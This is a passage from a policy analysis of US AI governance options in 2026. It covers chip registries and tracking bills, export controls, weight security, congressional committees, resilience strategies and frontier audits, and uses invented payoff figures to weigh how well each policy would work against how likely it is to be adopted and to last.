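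Marsh considers a related danger, that a more expert government could pass bad rules or concentrate control of AI in the executive. He thinks this is a minor drawback because the United States is fairly resistant to coups and much of the risk comes from company leaders acting in secret. That judgement matters a lot, because adding a seizure of power to the earlier example changed which policy came out best.

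The committee has gained champions since he wrote. In September 2026, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a November letter, Senator John Hickenlooper asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader to consider one (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for that post, replied with a plan for a bipartisan House-Senate committee, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

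These proposals are broader than Marsh's. Van Hollen wants the committee to help write legislation on many AI issues, whereas Marsh wanted a temporary inquiry into one. Hickenlooper also argues that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust. That argument may win over Democratic senators, but Republicans could reasonably see it as a reason not to support the committee.

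Secrecy is another problem. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) criticises Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's earlier work on AI in private. A committee that hears classified evidence has to close some meetings, so it would also need to hold public hearings and explain what it had kept secret.

### Policies that could help or harm

Marsh leaves export controls on AI chips out of his main recommendations because he doesn't know whether they are good or bad, and opinions within the AI Futures Project vary. The controls are meant to improve America's position if there is no agreement with China. A stronger position could lead China to negotiate or make the United States less willing to.

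Suppose an agreement to slow AI is worth 5 points each to the United States and China, and each signs only if it expects less than 5 points from racing. Export controls raise the United States' expected payoff from racing by 2 points and lower China's by 2.

| Situation | US payoff from racing, before and after controls | China's payoff from racing, before and after controls | Effect of the controls |
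|---|---|---|---|
| China is reluctant | 2, then 4 | 6, then 4 | China now prefers the agreement, so both sign |
| Both are willing | 4, then 6 | 4, then 2 | The United States now prefers to race, so there is no agreement |

If reaching an agreement is all that matters, the controls are worth having only if the first situation is more likely than the second. Better data on how many chips the controls block would not show which is more likely.

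The chip controls would also deny China computing power if advanced AI arrives soon. But they encourage smuggling, which hides chips from any later registry, and they give Chinese companies a reason to replace American suppliers. Marsh is somewhat more hopeful about controls on chipmaking equipment. He would prefer to use chip controls as an incentive, by allowing exports of chips with built-in means of verification.

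Securing model weights raises the same kind of doubt. The strongest level of protection, which Marsh calls SL5, would resist attacks by states. This would prevent a rival from catching up at once by stealing a leading model's weights. But better security could also hide an intelligence explosion, because outsiders would see less of what a company has built. It would also strengthen the incentive to race, because a company has less reason to race ahead if it expects its next model to be stolen. Independent inspectors, as in the revised package discussed earlier, could help with the secrecy but would not remove the added incentive to race.

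### Two strategies that avoid choosing a future

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller of RAND propose that the United States make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. This should deter aggression and keep later options open, whatever course AGI takes. The proposal draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when each side had less reason to strike first if the other could survive and retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller reject both trying to win the race to AGI and trying to slow it down.

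Much of this would be useful even if progress is slow, since ordinary cyberattacks also damage infrastructure. It would be most useful in a hostile rivalry, though China might interpret preparations to counter its weapons as preparations to attack. The strategy is weakest if alignment is hard. Because it does not limit the pace of development, it could leave the country well defended against China but still exposed to its own AI systems.

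*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, gives another argument for resilience. Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, so a country's gains will depend on the benefits left after subtracting the damage. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one country gains 10 points a year from advanced AI and loses 4 to accidents. Another starts two years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 2. Eight years after the first country started, both have 48 points, and the second then pulls ahead. The argument fails if the first country can use its two-year lead to stop the other from competing at all.

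In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock focus on the government's ability to regulate later. They want the government to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models before release, share findings with allies and write definitions that officials can update quickly. They also want comprehensive but voluntary standards for securing model weights. They argue that optimists and pessimists should both support this capacity, even if the two groups would use it differently.

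The essay lists five assumptions, including that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that competent institutions take a long time to build. MIRI's researchers would reject the second of these, and someone who expects AI to remain ordinary software might reject the first. Both could still accept parts of the programme, but for reasons other than the essay's argument.

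Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible and that taxpayers would bear the cost. That is plausible for a channel through which employees can report dangers, but less so for compulsory tests before release, which are also on their list and could delay a valuable product. They also argue that with so much at stake, almost anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth its cost. But slightly worsening the odds would then be just as bad, so the argument offers little help to someone with Muehlhauser's problem.

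Again, their programme could do the most harm in a scenario where someone seizes power. Flexible authority and detailed knowledge of every leading model would help any government act quickly, including an irresponsible one. Accelerationists could also object that the programme prepares the way for licensing, which was Dean Ball's objection to the June 2026 order.

### The chip bills as a live test

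Although the chip registry has no champion, a version of it made surprising progress in 2026. Senators from both parties supported a bill to require location tracking on advanced chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Republicans agreed to add the tracking requirement to the Senate's annual defence bill, along with other export controls.

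Three bills are now in the House's final version of that legislation:

- The Chip Security Act would require a way of checking whether exported chips have gone where the exporter said they would.
- The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and would apply American controls to their companies if they refused.
- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months.

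As introduced, the Chip Security Act would have authorised the Commerce Department to keep a record of each covered chip's location and user, according to PRIA, a service that summarises bills. That record would amount to about half of Marsh's registry. It would omit chips that never leave the United States, which are the ones China would most want to count before signing an agreement.

The bill's supporters also have a different purpose. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, backs location checks as a way to enforce export controls. A hawk and someone preparing for an agreement can therefore support the same database, but they would disagree about sharing it with Beijing.

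The costs fall on well-organised companies. A trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google urged Congress to leave out the tracking requirement. It argued that even the impression of growing government control would make foreign customers distrust American technology. Anthropic was an exception to the industry's lobbying. The Dutch government opposed the equipment bill on behalf of ASML, which makes the machines, and Beijing denounced all three measures in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

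Congress has also pushed back the tracking requirement. The original bill gave chipmakers 180 days to comply, while the text that the US House of Representatives (2026) published in June gives the government a year to impose the rule. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, guesses that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also points out that inspections are only one of several permitted methods. They need only be "periodic", which could give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

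The three bills would perform differently across scenarios. If progress is slow, each would reduce companies' sales or add to their work while preventing little harm. In a hostile rivalry, all three could help, provided the location checks work. If alignment is hard, location records might support a later agreement with China, but the sales ban could help or hurt, as described above. Congress is voting on the bills together, so the one with the strongest case for robustness across scenarios depends on the same coalition as one with a much weaker case.

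### Why some goals lack champions

The table compares the goals on who would pay and who supports them. Its second and third columns are partly judgements.

| Goal | Who bears the cost | Likely opponents | Visible backing by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chipmakers and exporters | Trade groups and Beijing | Strong for exported chips, little for domestic ones |
| Data centres that run but don't train models | Taxpayers, then data-centre owners | Leading AI companies and accelerationists | Little, beyond support for related controls |
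| Congressional committee | Existing committees, which would lose influence | Their chairs, and critics of secret hearings | Several Democratic senators |
| Weights secured against states | Developers | Developers that want to move fast | No campaign like the one on chips |
| AGI Rideout | Taxpayers and infrastructure operators | Those who want to win the race and those who want to slow it | No camp has adopted it |
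| Radical Optionality | Taxpayers, and developers if tests are compulsory | Accelerationists | Several parts are in federal bills |

The gaps exist partly because every camp can think a goal is worth having without any camp making it a priority. Suppose all four camps think there is a 10 per cent chance of an attempt to seize power. A safeguard would gain 6 points if that happened and lose 0.2 points otherwise. Each camp approves of the safeguard because its expected payoff is 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.42. But if each camp also has a favourite goal worth 3 points, none will use its limited influence to promote the safeguard. Jackson sees a similar gap in thinking about AI's future, much of which has focused on extinction or abundance and neglected the futures in between, where resilience matters a great deal.

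This is made worse because Nvidia knows what it could lose from a ban on sales and employs people to prevent one, while the people who would benefit from a verifiable agreement ten years from now don't yet know that they would. Marsh expects leading AI companies to be very powerful by the time governments need to verify an agreement, which is one reason he wants the retrofit ready before then.

Some goals also don't fit the way any camp talks about AI. A strategy for surviving the race without winning it is harder to explain to a donor than "beat China" or "stop the race", and hawks and safety advocates could each see it as a concession to the other. The chip registry avoided this problem when hawks presented it as a way to catch smugglers. The retrofit could gain support in a similar way, because Hickenlooper wants the Senate to consider banning AI systems from improving themselves without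 human control, and any such ban would need a way to check what data centres are doing.

### What missing support might reveal

The earlier objection about who chooses the scenarios applies to these goals too. Marsh leaves out slow progress, Winter and Bullock are optimistic about AI's benefits, and RAND's strategists begin with rivalry between states. A sceptic can reply that the camps know about these goals but don't champion them because they have considered futures the writers left out or noticed problems the writers missed.

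The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the Chip Security Act with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a backdoor. Supporters repeatedly promised that the Clipper chip was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw, and it lost political support. The centre fears that the Act's location checks would also create vulnerabilities, and doubts that they would be reliable at scale. The Heritage Foundation answers that the delay in a chip's signals could prove its location without the chip sending any other data. Engineers can test that claim, and Congress would learn more from a test than from counting each side's supporters.

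The trade group's complaint about trust deserves a similar check. It serves the members' interests, but if foreign customers did switch to other suppliers, the United States would lose some of its ability to track chips. An analyst could ask those customers what they would buy instead.

A goal's lack of support is weaker evidence of a flaw when the camps have never examined it. The 42–0 vote shows that a bipartisan committee saw no decisive problem with chip tracking, though it is little evidence about the parts of a registry that the bill omits. The retrofit has had no comparable scrutiny. A trial in a few small data centres would show whether operators can get round the retrofit and how much it slows their work, for a small fraction of the cost of a national programme.

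Muehlhauser's experience still supports the sceptic's view, because people who badly wanted to find clearly good goals, and had money to spend on them, found few. Marsh's restraint is somewhat reassuring, since he recommends only a handful of policies and explains how five other popular ones could backfire.

### Plans kept ready for a crisis

A goal that lacks enough support today may become feasible very quickly. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that President George W. Bush planned to reduce America's global commitments until the attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed the plan. They expect that some ideas about AI that seem infeasible now will look obvious in hindsight, and they want officials to work out practical steps before events force them to.

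The chip bills are a recent, smaller-scale precedent. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). The new bills had bipartisan support by September 2026, but the industry was lobbying against them and the defence bill was stuck until after the elections.

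A scandal then weakened Nvidia's position. US prosecutors were investigating whether Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, had helped smuggle Nvidia products into China; Megaspeed denies this. Lawmakers questioned chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive who US officials allege is a Chinese spy. On 3 December Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

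By then Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled his support for the bills for the first time, as Political Wire noted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval allowed lawmakers to include them in the defence bill. By 9 December Congress was on track to pass all three within days.

Most of the support existed before the scandal, and committees had already debated the texts for months. The scandal helped to remove the last obstacles, and lawmakers could act at once because they had something to vote on. But only part of the scandal was relevant to policy. Evidence of smuggling is a good reason to track chips, but an executive's private life has no bearing on whether tracking works or whether a sales ban makes an agreement with China more likely.

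A crisis tends to help the plans that address it. Anger about smuggling helped anti-smuggling measures but not the retrofit or efforts to secure weights. People who want those goals would need a different crisis, perhaps the theft of a leading model, and they cannot know which crisis will come.

They can estimate whether preparing a plan is worthwhile. If preparing it subtracts 1 point and using it would add 10, preparation is worthwhile when the chance of a suitable crisis is above 10 per cent. That chance includes only crises that come after the plan is ready and before it is too late for the plan to help. Congress could set up a committee within weeks if the resolution were written in advance. The retrofit needs working hardware and trained installers, so a crisis next year would come too soon unless the research had already begun.

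Bad plans can also be prepared ahead of time. Marsh's uncertain list includes preparing to sabotage foreign data centres and a "Manhattan Project" for AI, and frightened officials might adopt either. Setting the triggers in advance, as in an if-then protocol, and giving each plan an expiry date would make it harder to use the wrong one. Marsh's committee already has a two-year time limit.

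## Choosing goals when the two properties conflict

Advocates with limited time and money often have to choose between a goal that would do more good and one that more people will accept. A practical politician might reply that this conflict is artificial, because a policy's political chances are part of how it performs. A policy that no legislature passes does no good in any scenario, and one that the next legislature repeals may do little more.

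### Value, adoption and survival

The politician is right that all of this matters to someone deciding what to work on. But the objection combines three quantities that an analyst can estimate separately. Let v(s) be the policy's payoff in scenario s if a government adopts it, a the chance of adoption, and d the chance that the policy then lasts long enough to do its work. If early repeal leaves nothing behind, then:

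expected payoff in s = a × d × v(s)

The result of this multiplication alone doesn't show an advocate what to do next. Suppose one policy is worth 1.4 points and has a 60 per cent chance of adoption, while another is worth 4.2 points and has a 20 per cent chance. If both would last, each scores 0.84. The policy worth 1.4 points mainly needs a better design, and the one worth 4.2 mainly needs allies.

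A single score also makes harmful policies look safe when they are unlikely to be adopted. In the worked example, licensing scores −4 if progress is slow, but a 5 per cent chance of adoption shrinks that to −0.2, which looks negligible. If advocates chose licensing for that reason and then made it popular, they would make the full harm more likely.

The chance of adoption may also depend on the scenario. The undecided official, who puts slow progress at 60 per cent and each fast scenario at 20, expects the package of verification research and secure data centres to be worth 1.4 if adopted. With a 20 per cent chance of adoption, the combined score is 0.28. But suppose Congress would rarely pay for the package if progress were slow and often would if it were fast, so that the chances are 5 per cent and 42.5 per cent. The average is still 20 per cent, yet the expected payoff is:

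0.6 × 0.05 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0.425 × 5 = 0.82

This is nearly three times the combined score, because Congress would adopt the package mostly in the futures where it helps. The figure would be lower if Congress acted too late.

### Where extra effort does the most good

The same official values the transparency law at 1.4 if adopted. Suppose an organisation could spend a year campaigning for either policy, and this would raise the transparency law's chance of adoption from 0.60 to 0.70, or the package's from 0.05 to 0.20.

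| | Transparency law | Verification and security |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff if adopted | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Increase in chance of adoption | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Expected gain from the campaign | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Gain if progress is slow | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Gain if alignment is hard | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Gain under hostile rivalry | 0 | 0.75 |

The transparency law remains far more likely to pass, but the campaign for the package does more good. The good a campaign does depends on how much it changes the chance of adoption, not on how high that chance already is. An organisation that backed whichever laws were most likely to pass would spend much of its money on laws that were going to pass anyway.

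The result is easy to overturn. If the campaign raised the package's chance only to 0.14, the gain would fall to about 0.13, slightly less than for the transparency law. Advocates of unpopular causes tend to be optimistic about their own influence, and an increase from 5 to 20 per cent is a lot to claim. Differences in durability could also overturn the result. If the transparency law had a 90 per cent chance of lasting and the package only 50 per cent, the gains would be 0.126 for the law and 0.105 for the package.

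### Whether broad support makes laws last

Many politicians assume that laws with broad support last longer. The sponsors of the June 2026 federal draft, Obernolte and Trahan, used this as one argument for it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes them as writing that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". Research on American laws gives that claim mixed support.

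Congress amends some major laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone for decades. To explain why, Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined the political conditions when each law passed. These included whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, and how far the House and Senate disagreed ideologically. They found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws made by strong, unified ones. They argue that a unified coalition can entrench the policy it wants against later change.

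This counts against the sponsors' claim, but less than it may seem to, because Maltzman and Shipan studied amendment, which can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. An incident-reporting law that Congress tightened every two years would look short-lived by this measure, though its supporters might welcome the changes. Divided government is also a poor proxy for which camps accepted a law and why.

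*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed federal programmes instead of laws. It covered all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress cut, altered or eliminated programmes at high rates, and did so more often when control of Congress had changed parties. For example, eliminations rose sharply in President Reagan's first year.

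That finding is more favourable to the sponsors, since a programme with supporters in both parties should be at less risk after an election. But this is an inference from what happens when power changes hands, not a direct comparison of popular and unpopular programmes. The two studies are compatible, because a united majority may write a law that is hard to amend while the majority lasts, and then see its programmes cut after it loses power.

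Concessions that help a law pass can also make it easier to undo. The legal scholar Scheffler (2024) calls such conflicts "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" and uses them to help explain what happened to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Congress and the courts have since repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some of which never took effect. One was a tax on expensive employer health plans, which Congress postponed repeatedly and repealed in 2019. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would create a similar risk, since opponents would have time to remove provisions before anybody benefited from them.

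To judge whether a law will last, an analyst should ask who would want to repeal it after the next change of power and whether they could, rather than rely on its list of endorsements. Even a law that every camp endorsed could be repealed if it was a modus vivendi, a compromise that each side keeps only while the balance of power holds.

How long a law needs to last also depends on the scenario. A disclosure law has to survive many elections if AI changes the economy over decades, but it only has to last until 2028 if the most important decisions come then. In the second scenario, when the law takes effect matters more than how long it lasts.

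### Taking what can pass now

Anton Leicht made the best-known case for accepting an available compromise. According to Transformer's summary of his argument for the June draft, holding out for a Democratic Congress to pass something better would delay the federal capacity he considered urgent, and that delay might be very harmful.

Leicht gave further reasons in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written before the draft appeared. He predicted that safety advocates and accelerationists would both lose influence as ordinary voters began to care about AI. Voters worry about jobs and children, so politicians would write laws about those. Child-safety groups and unions could easily join safety advocates to defeat a ban on state laws, because the ban threatened policies that each group wanted, but they would have little reason to fight for rules on frontier models. If a large bill did include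 such rules, they would be among the first clauses that lobbyists could remove. Leicht therefore urged the two camps to trade narrow but strong safety rules for somewhat broader preemption while they still had the influence.

The record of state legislation gives the general approach some support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the heaviest state approaches to frontier models failed to gain support, while more moderate ones became law. The argument can also count against waiting for Congress at all. In 2025, a writer in Lawfare accepted that preferring uniform national rules probably improves laws on average, but argued for abandoning that preference whenever it stops doing so.

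Events in 2026 partly contradicted Leicht. He had doubted that "warning shots" would do much for frontier safety, but stronger bills followed the summer's incidents. His view on delay held up better, since none of those bills has become law. It was also unclear whether his compromise could pass, and his strategy of taking what can pass depends on that. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

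The main weakness of the strategy is that a modest law may block a better one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. He worried less about the existing state laws it would displace than about the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks became harder to deny. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress, so if the draft stopped states from acting, the country might be stuck indefinitely with rules written for the models of 2026.

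### Holding out for what the hard scenarios need

Other advocates would refuse a weak law and keep working for one that could handle fast progress and hard alignment. Their strongest argument is that some measures have no useful weaker version. If a developer is about to use a dangerous system internally, requiring a report six months later won't help, however many camps support the requirement.

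They can take some encouragement from recent history. Safety groups rejected the June draft, and by December there were stronger bills that left state laws in place. The new Congress may also be more receptive, since Democrats are set to hold both chambers in January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). President Trump could still veto a bill.

Bullock points out that if people hold out and no legislation passes, officials will still respond to frightening models case by case. They did this when they used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable, with doubtful legal authority and no due process for the company. Bullock thinks that people who rejected the June draft outright underestimated this problem. People who hold out also have to be right about what the hard scenarios need, and Muehlhauser's experience suggests that this is difficult.

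The choice between accepting a weak law now and waiting for a strong one can depend on how much time remains before the decisive period ends. Suppose the weak law would be worth 1 point a year. The strong law would be worth 3 points a year, but it could not start for two years, has only a 50 per cent chance of passing, and becomes impossible if the weak law passes. If T years remain, the weak law is worth T points and waiting has an expected value of 1.5 × (T − 2). The two are equal at six years. With three years left, the weak law is worth 3 points and waiting is worth 1.5. With ten years left, the weak law is worth 10 points and waiting is worth 12.

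So people who expect fast progress often have the most reason to take the weak law, even though they are the most likely to find it inadequate. But if the weak law would do nothing in the scenario they fear, starting it sooner doesn't help, and even a small chance of the strong law is better. Leicht and someone who holds out for the strong law could agree about every date and still disagree about whether audits and a larger testing body would make any difference to a misaligned system.

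Advocates also don't have to choose if the weak law doesn't rule out the strong one. They can accept the weak law and keep campaigning for the strong one, so removing preemption, or at least limiting its scope and duration, is worth fighting for.

### Dividing the effort

Advocates can also work on both kinds of goal at once. Winter and Bullock's programme, for example, would avoid overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to act later. Organisations can also divide the work, with one negotiating over the bill before Congress while another develops equipment for verifying a future treaty.

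Dividing effort works best when the early work on each goal achieves the most. Suppose half a year's campaigning would raise the transparency law from 0.60 to 0.67, and the other half would raise the verification package from 0.05 to 0.17. The gains are 0.098 and 0.168, or 0.27 in total, more than the 0.21 from spending the whole year on the package.

But lobbying often achieves little until it reaches a certain scale. If half a year on each raised the law only to 0.66 and the package only to 0.07, the total gain would be 0.11, less than the gain from either full campaign. This is the main weakness of dividing effort, and small organisations are especially exposed to it.

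The two lines of work can also undermine each other. A group that supports a federal bill with broad preemption can hardly ask California to pass a stricter law next year. Separate organisations may have the same problem if legislators treat them as one camp and cite the moderate group's support as proof that the stricter group is unreasonable. Research on verification and a campaign for incident reporting make a better pair because they don't conflict in this way.

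### Recording the two properties separately

The following procedure keeps the information that a single score would hide:

1. Write the goal as a provision that passes the specification test.
2. List the scenarios, the measure of performance and the rival policies, then estimate what the goal would achieve in each scenario if adopted.
3. Record what each camp would do about the goal, and why.
4. Estimate the chances of adoption and of lasting, and how much further effort would change them.
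5. Note which later policies the goal would make easier or rule out.

Steps 2 and 3 should involve different people if possible, so that knowing a goal is popular doesn't improve its scores.

One example is the proposal to require the largest frontier developers to hire a federally licensed auditor to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. Bullock explains that the licence matters because developers choose and pay their own auditors under Illinois's law, and those auditors may end up competing to cause the least trouble. A federal agency could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of careless audit firms. Auditors could also examine developers' actual practices when the published documents give little detail. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory terms.

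The scores below are judgements, on the same scale as the earlier worked example. They assume that a developer may ignore the auditor's advice.

| Scenario | Payoff if adopted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 1 | Auditors find ordinary failures, at a modest cost to a few large companies |
| Fast progress, hard alignment | 1 | Auditors may notice a danger, but nobody has to act on it |
| Fast progress, hostile rivalry | 0 | Better security roughly offsets delays and the risk of leaks |

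The audits are never harmful, but their maximum regret is 5, the same as the transparency law's. Forcing developers to act on the findings would help if alignment is hard but would not reduce the maximum regret, because audits would still fall 5 points short of the best policy under hostile rivalry.

The camps' positions are also partly guesswork:

| Camp | Position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
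| Safety advocates | Active support | Broad preemption |
| AI ethics advocates | Toleration, since the audits cover catastrophic risk and not discrimination | Loss of state laws they rely on |
| National-security hawks | No clear objection | Evidence that findings could reach Beijing |
| Accelerationists | Acceptance only as part of a bargain | Removal of preemption |

Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan have already tried to make audits easier to accept by moving them from the much broader June draft into the stand-alone FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte stressing that the act focuses on the largest developers. His support may still depend on preemption.

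Bullock suggests a compromise in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting would override only state rules on the same subjects. He expects most safety advocates would then support the bill or stay neutral. Accelerationists might reject such narrow preemption.

Suppose the compromise would raise the chance of adoption from 15 to 25 per cent, and that the law would last either way. Under the undecided official's probabilities, the audits are worth 0.8 if adopted. Without preemption, their expected value is 0.15 × 0.8, or 0.12. If preemption removes state laws worth c points, the expected value of the compromise is 0.25 × (0.8 − c), so it is worthwhile only if c is below 0.32. Bullock judged that the June draft as a whole would do harm. That would be true of this bill if c were above 0.8, and each new supporter would then make the harm more likely.
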